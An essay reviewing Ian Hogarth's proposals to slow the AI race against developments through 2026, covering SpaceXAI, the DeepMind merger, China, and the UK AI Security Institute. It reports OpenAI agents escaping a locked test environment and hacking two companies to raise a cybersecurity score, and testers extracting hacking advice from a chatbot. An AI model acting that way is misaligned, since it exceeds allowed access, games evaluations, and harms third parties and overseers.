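In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). People familiar with the deal put xAI's share of that value at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and raised about $75 billion, the largest flotation ever (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*).

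The company changed its name to SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

The 10,000 GPUs that attracted so much attention in 2023 now seem few. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 670,000 AI chips at the company's Colossus complex in Memphis. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI planned to add that many during 2026, for a total of about 1.44 million. That is about 144 times the Twitter figure, and each chip is also much faster now.

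SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1, part of the complex, to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. It rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

This is strange behaviour for a company in a winner-takes-all race, because Anthropic competes directly with SpaceXAI. A company that cared only about finishing first would not lease a data centre to a rival at any price, but SpaceX evidently also wanted the rent of $15 billion a year. Hogarth's account of the race leaves out ordinary commercial motives like this one. Unfortunately, the deal probably did nothing to slow the race, because chips that SpaceX could not use well went to a company that could.

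SpaceXAI's models have been close to the best, but not consistently. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of AI model tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. That was two points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok 4.7 followed in September with safety upgrades, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

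Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the index in October. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, a Google model came sixth, and no Grok model led any of the nine tests. Grok had clearly fallen in the ranking, although scores from the two versions are not comparable because the company replaced or upgraded several tests.

### The Google merger

The merger of 20 April 2023 put Demis Hassabis in charge of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. Two people who spoke anonymously to Alba and Love said he would no longer manage large teams. James Manyika took over Google Research, the division that Brain was leaving.

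In his message to staff, published by Google DeepMind, Hassabis put Eli Collins in charge of products and added Zoubin Ghahramani to the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research.

Hassabis wrote that the merger would help them reach a future transformed by AI "faster". He said that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" required solving very hard problems, which called for "greater speed", closer collaboration and simpler decisions. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

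Google merged two of the best AI laboratories in the world, and its managers said openly that they were doing it to go faster. This is awkward for Hogarth, who a week earlier had urged the leading laboratories to coordinate more closely "or even merge their efforts". He cited OpenAI's charter, which he said expressed a willingness to "merge and assist". The charter actually promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

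Google already owned both Google Brain and DeepMind. If the two companies in the example merge, they have no one left to beat and no longer have a reason to skip the tests. When two teams inside one company merge, they still have a competitor, and they can now pool their staff and computers against it. Hogarth's proposal would only work if it included most of the serious contestants. He had wanted something like that, but companies can easily follow the advice to merge in a way that makes the race worse.

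Arguably, the merger at least put all this work under one person who took the danger seriously. Later that spring, Hassabis and the head of OpenAI signed a letter of caution about AI from the Center for AI Safety, which Metz and McBride mention in their article on xAI. Hassabis, like Musk, therefore signed a public warning within weeks of setting out to build AI faster.

### DeepMind's independence and safety work

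DeepMind had stood somewhat apart from the rest of Google since Google bought it in 2014. Colleagues saw it as a place for ideas that might never be used in Google's products, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had counted it among its "Other Bets". This began to change before the merger, when Alphabet announced in February 2023 that it would move DeepMind's costs into the corporate accounts. After the merger, Hassabis had a head of products among his senior managers and had to work closely with Google's product teams. He lost some independence from Google but gained control of its other major AI laboratory, which may have left him better off.

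There is much less evidence about safety. Hassabis named people to run products and research, but he named nobody to run safety and set no test that a model must pass before release. Google Research kept its work on "responsible AI", which left some of the people who studied the harms of AI in a different division from those building the largest models. This doesn't prove neglect, since Legg led DeepMind's alignment team and helped choose the members of the Scientific Board, and a reorganisation memo would not normally include a testing policy. Employees complained about rushed products before the merger, so it cannot have caused those complaints. Hogarth's headcount of alignment researchers also dates from before the merger, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind's share rose or fell afterwards.

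### The Gemini models

The merger seems to have helped Google move faster. Google announced its first Gemini models less than eight months later. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon 50 points, eight fewer than the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, though Argon came first in a test of automating office work. A day later Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, ranked Google's Carbon model first, with nine points more than Argon. Google had released Carbon only to selected users.

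Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Neon ranked third behind newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was trailing badly in early 2023 and now competes for first place. The merger should not get all the credit, because nobody knows how Brain and DeepMind would have done separately with the same money and chips. Catching up has meant releasing a major model every couple of weeks, which probably leaves little time to test each one.

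### China

American and European researchers also told Hogarth they were hurrying because they feared that if they slowed down, China might build AGI first, and that it might not share western values. Hogarth thought China was probably in no position to "race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI", because the United States and its allies had restricted sales of the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. He also doubted that the Communist Party would let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping.

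China has not taken the lead. The October 2026 index compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with all others. The leading open models are Chinese, so this gives a fair idea of the gap, although the index does not compare countries. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, counts as open although Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

| Test | Best Chinese open model | Leading model |
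|---|---|---|
| Whole index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Coding in real projects | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Scientific research tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Hard physics problems | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |

A closed Chinese model could have scored higher than Kimi, but every model outside the top six scored 50 or less, so China's best was between 8 and 12 points behind the leader. In the previous version of the index, the best open model was only 3 points behind. The gap may have grown partly because 60 per cent of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which developers cannot train their models on. If so, the Chinese models' scores on the older tests overstated their ability.

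It is harder to tell whether the chip restrictions are the reason China has trailed. American companies also started with more money and experience, so China might have trailed without any sanctions. Hogarth's argument about the Communist Party has not been properly tested, because nobody in China has built an AI more powerful than Xi Jinping. The party has at least allowed several companies to get fairly close to the best American models.

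Hogarth was right about who would lead, but this reduces the pressure to race less than he might have hoped. A company can feel that pressure even when it is ahead, and an American laboratory that stopped for a year would now have to worry about Moonshot as well as OpenAI.

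## Slowing down: Hogarth's proposals and the British taskforce

People who want to slow AI down can mean different things. A pause temporarily stops some kinds of training, as the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed. Pacing lets training continue but limits how quickly one model can follow another, for example with a compulsory wait. Licensing requires companies to get a regulator's permission to train or sell certain systems. Public ownership moves the work from companies to governments.

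Some of these proposals might not slow anything down. A licensing office that approved every application within a week would barely delay anyone, and a well-funded public laboratory might work faster than the companies it replaced.

### What Hogarth proposed

Hogarth called the pause letter a "valuable first step", but most of the proposals in his essay were closer to licensing or public ownership.

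Hogarth's most modest proposal was for governments to hold hearings. The heads of AI companies would testify under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI and how confident they were of aligning it. Legislators would demand a complete record of the security problems found in testing, and independent experts would cross-examine the companies. Hearings alone wouldn't slow AI development, but legislators can't regulate it sensibly if only the companies know what is going on.

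Hogarth also wanted governments to regulate access to the newest chips. He thought they had until the end of 2023 to do this, while the laboratories were still waiting for their next hardware. He didn't explain who should get the chips or on what conditions. In practice, this would be a kind of licensing for hardware instead of models.

Hogarth's most drastic idea was a thought experiment called "The Island". Everyone trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility, on computers cut off from outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be a crime. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only once it was "provably safe". Nobody knew how to prove that, so the Island would have amounted to an indefinite ban on selling God-like AI.

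Hogarth didn't say who would run the Island, but he mentioned Cern as a precedent for handing risky research to an intergovernmental organisation. He later supported "a practical plan" to turn the AI companies into a similar organisation. He suggested that the leading laboratories could merge voluntarily in the meantime. A merger would reduce competition but leave the technology under private control.

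### Viruses and particle physics

To justify such strict rules, Hogarth compared God-like AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He wrote that this work was subject to "strict international regulation" and that moratoria had sometimes halted it.

Hogarth overstated how strictly this research is regulated. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but has no inspectors, and each country makes its own rules for civilian laboratories. In 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories, the American government announced the best-known moratorium, which stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS until 2017. Scientists with private money could legally have continued.

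This precedent suggests that a government can quickly halt dangerous research it is paying for, but governments were not paying for GPT-4. AI should still be easier to police in one respect, because the largest models need thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, while scientists can alter a virus in a fairly small laboratory.

For narrow AI, Hogarth suggested rules like those for new drugs, which have to pass clinical trials before they go on sale. If a government applied such rules to all narrow AI, even the developer of a spam filter would need to run trials.

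Cern is a weaker comparison. European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators and to keep their physicists from leaving for America. They had no profit motive to remove, because no company was selling particle physics. The Island would need secrecy and a monopoly, whereas Cern's convention requires it to make its results public, and nobody has outlawed accelerators elsewhere. Cern still shows that governments can run an expensive laboratory together for decades.

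The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer but discouraging precedent. The United States proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic work, an idea Robert Oppenheimer had helped develop. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was working. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Objections to the Island

A ban on building God-like AI would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell beforehand whether a training run will produce it. A government could instead ban runs above a certain amount of compute, and it could track the chips, since most come from Nvidia. But developers keep learning to do more with the same compute, so any fixed limit would gradually become too high.

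Sealing the facility would also be difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident is a good argument for cutting the Island off from the internet completely, and a reason to distrust anyone who promises that a facility is secure.

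Hogarth was angry that a few companies could make decisions affecting everyone, but the Island would put those decisions in even fewer hands, and its managers would have no competitors. As an intergovernmental body, it would answer to its member governments, many of which answer to voters, but this is reassuring only if the members could agree to overrule the managers, who would understand the technology much better than they did.

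Finally, China might carry on while everyone else stopped. Hogarth thought the restrictions on chip sales had put China too far behind to take the lead, which would leave some time to negotiate. There is less time now. The AI Security Institute, as the British taskforce is now called, compared open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks and found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the American companies alone stopped for six months, they could lose most of their lead, at least in cybersecurity. That is a strong reason to include China in any agreement, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody can control.

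### The taskforce in April 2023

The British taskforce was meant to develop AI and spread its use, not to slow it down. Ministers had announced it before Hogarth's essay, and the government's press release of 24 April was mostly about economic growth. The taskforce would spend £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, to build "sovereign" national capabilities in foundation models and encourage their use across the economy. The government expected the first pilot projects within six months. It also gave the taskforce a part in directing about £900 million of separate spending on computing. Officials cited research suggesting that widespread adoption could triple national productivity growth.

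Safety was one of the taskforce's several aims, but Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that safety and reliability were the most important capabilities to develop and that the taskforce would prioritise them. She said people and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it. Hogarth had a rather different idea of safety, since he wanted governments to hold back the most powerful systems until they were safe.

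### Hogarth's appointment

The government's emphasis had changed by 18 June, when it announced Hogarth as chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Safety research was now a "key focus" for the coming months, in preparation for a global summit on AI safety that Britain would host later in the year. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The announcement still covered economic opportunities but no longer mentioned public-service pilots or procurement.

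There is no direct evidence that the essay got Hogarth the job. The government explained its choice by his State of AI reports, business experience and industry connections, and did not mention the essay. Only the order of events is documented: he published the essay on 13 April, the government was still looking for a chair on 24 April, and his term began on 12 June. The essay may have helped by making his views well known at the right moment, but he was a plausible candidate without it.

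A meeting at Downing Street in May 2023 may also explain the new emphasis on safety. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, and later recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces the institute's origin to this meeting. The taskforce already existed, but the meeting fell between the two announcements and may have changed the taskforce's purpose, in which case the heads of the leading companies helped to create the institute that now tests their models.

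### The shares he sold

Hogarth owned part of Anthropic, which would have been a conflict of interest when he supervised tests of its models. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials considered it out of scope. Faculty's chief executive had praised the taskforce in the April press release.

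The terms fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened between then and the sale, including his own actions. He also agreed not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

This turned out to be very expensive. The Star reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Shares worth $1,000 at the first valuation would be worth $225,000 at the second, or somewhat less because new shares have been issued since. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the reporters.

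The sales removed Hogarth's most obvious conflict of interest but not all of them, because he remained a partner at his venture capital firm, Plural. He agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, but he could still benefit from such companies as a passive minority investor in a collective fund.

Matt Clifford, who advised ministers on the taskforce while they looked for a chair, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

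### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that it had 23 technical researchers. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That is a large budget for a body of this kind; its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. But renting the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX costs Anthropic about as much every two days as the institute receives in a year.

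Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's current name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it better reflected the institute's work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Hogarth agreed and said the focus had been on security "from the start", Sims reported in the magazine Security Matters. That description is generous, because in 2023 the government had talked mainly about safety. The institute's work probably changed less than its name, since it kept its research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that might misbehave.

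The institute tests models before and after release and tells the companies what it finds. According to The Star, it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

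The AI Security Institute can't stop a release because it has no regulatory power. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 whether it would get any, the minister described it as committed to scientific research into the most serious risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In April 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that its role was to gather evidence to inform the government. After the OpenAI escape, the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still enough.

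The institute's limited access is another weak point. It describes its access to the companies' development methods as "privileged", but The Star reported that its researchers were not told how the top models were trained. Access also depends on the US government. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, one speaker said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to restrict Mythos and Fable to US citizens.

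Henry de Zoete became the institute's director in August 2026, replacing an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. By then the government had scrapped the institute's parent department. It had also set up an AI taskforce under its former science minister, Patrick Vallance, as Saran (2026) reported in July in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*. This taskforce is separate from Hogarth's, though the two are easily confused.

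Hogarth is probably still the institute's chair. The government's register lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025, but officials last updated that page in February 2025. He was chair when the New York Times interviewed him in May 2026, and the institute's website still listed him in June. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not announce a new chair.

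### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister. As Sunak's AI adviser, de Zoete had helped set up the institute, and Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce. The government published their four-page letter the next day, and the institute posted it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

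Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know whether AI would go on to improve itself without human involvement, as Hogarth had predicted at the end of his essay. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

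Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is alarming, although some of the increase could come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks.

He responded with four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the institute will draft standards for them to discuss. The Budget also provided £500 million for testing of the kind the institute does, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

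None of the four principles limits how fast AI can be developed, and Burnham did not say what would happen to a developer who failed a check. He can't do much alone, since the leading companies are American. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could lead on this through the G20 but needed the support of the United States and China.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

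By then several AI companies were asking for something similar. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an international agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Amodei, its chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments moved as slowly as Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

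On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for one. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

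The request is much more cautious than the pause letter's, but it came from people who were building the systems. Altman, who had criticised the pause letter, said on a podcast quoted by Axios that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. He also said the July escape had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. His plan combines pacing with something close to licensing and leaves the companies in private hands.

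Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In September, Krasodomski (2026) had taken Anthropic's warning more seriously in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, but did not want it used as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

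The criticism has some merit, because a large company can afford inspectors and risk assessments more easily than a start-up. But the compulsory wait would mostly restrain whoever had the strongest model, and competitors could use those two or three months to catch up.

### What came of the proposals

The hearing Hogarth wanted took place within five weeks. On 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee, alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a scientist who had signed the pause letter. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. Marcus did some of the cross-examination Hogarth had wanted. When he remarked that Altman had not revealed his worst fear, Altman said he most feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. But the senators did not get a complete record of OpenAI's security problems.

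Governments missed the chance to control chips during 2023. The United States tightened its limits on sales to China that October but did not ration chips at home. Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, around the time the largest models were reaching that threshold.

| Proposal | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hearings under oath (Hogarth) | Altman testified in May 2023; no complete record of security problems |
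| Control of access to new chips in 2023 (Hogarth) | Tighter export limits only |
| The Island (Hogarth) | No country has tried it |
| A Cern-like body (Hogarth) | None; the British institute tests models but does not replace the companies |
| Merging the leading laboratories (Hogarth) | Google combined its own two teams; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete |
| Tools for pacing AI research ("Pacing the Frontier") | No international system yet; Britain plans to raise AI safety at the G20 |
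| Inspections, power to block training, and a wait between models (Amodei) | Proposed in November 2026; not law |
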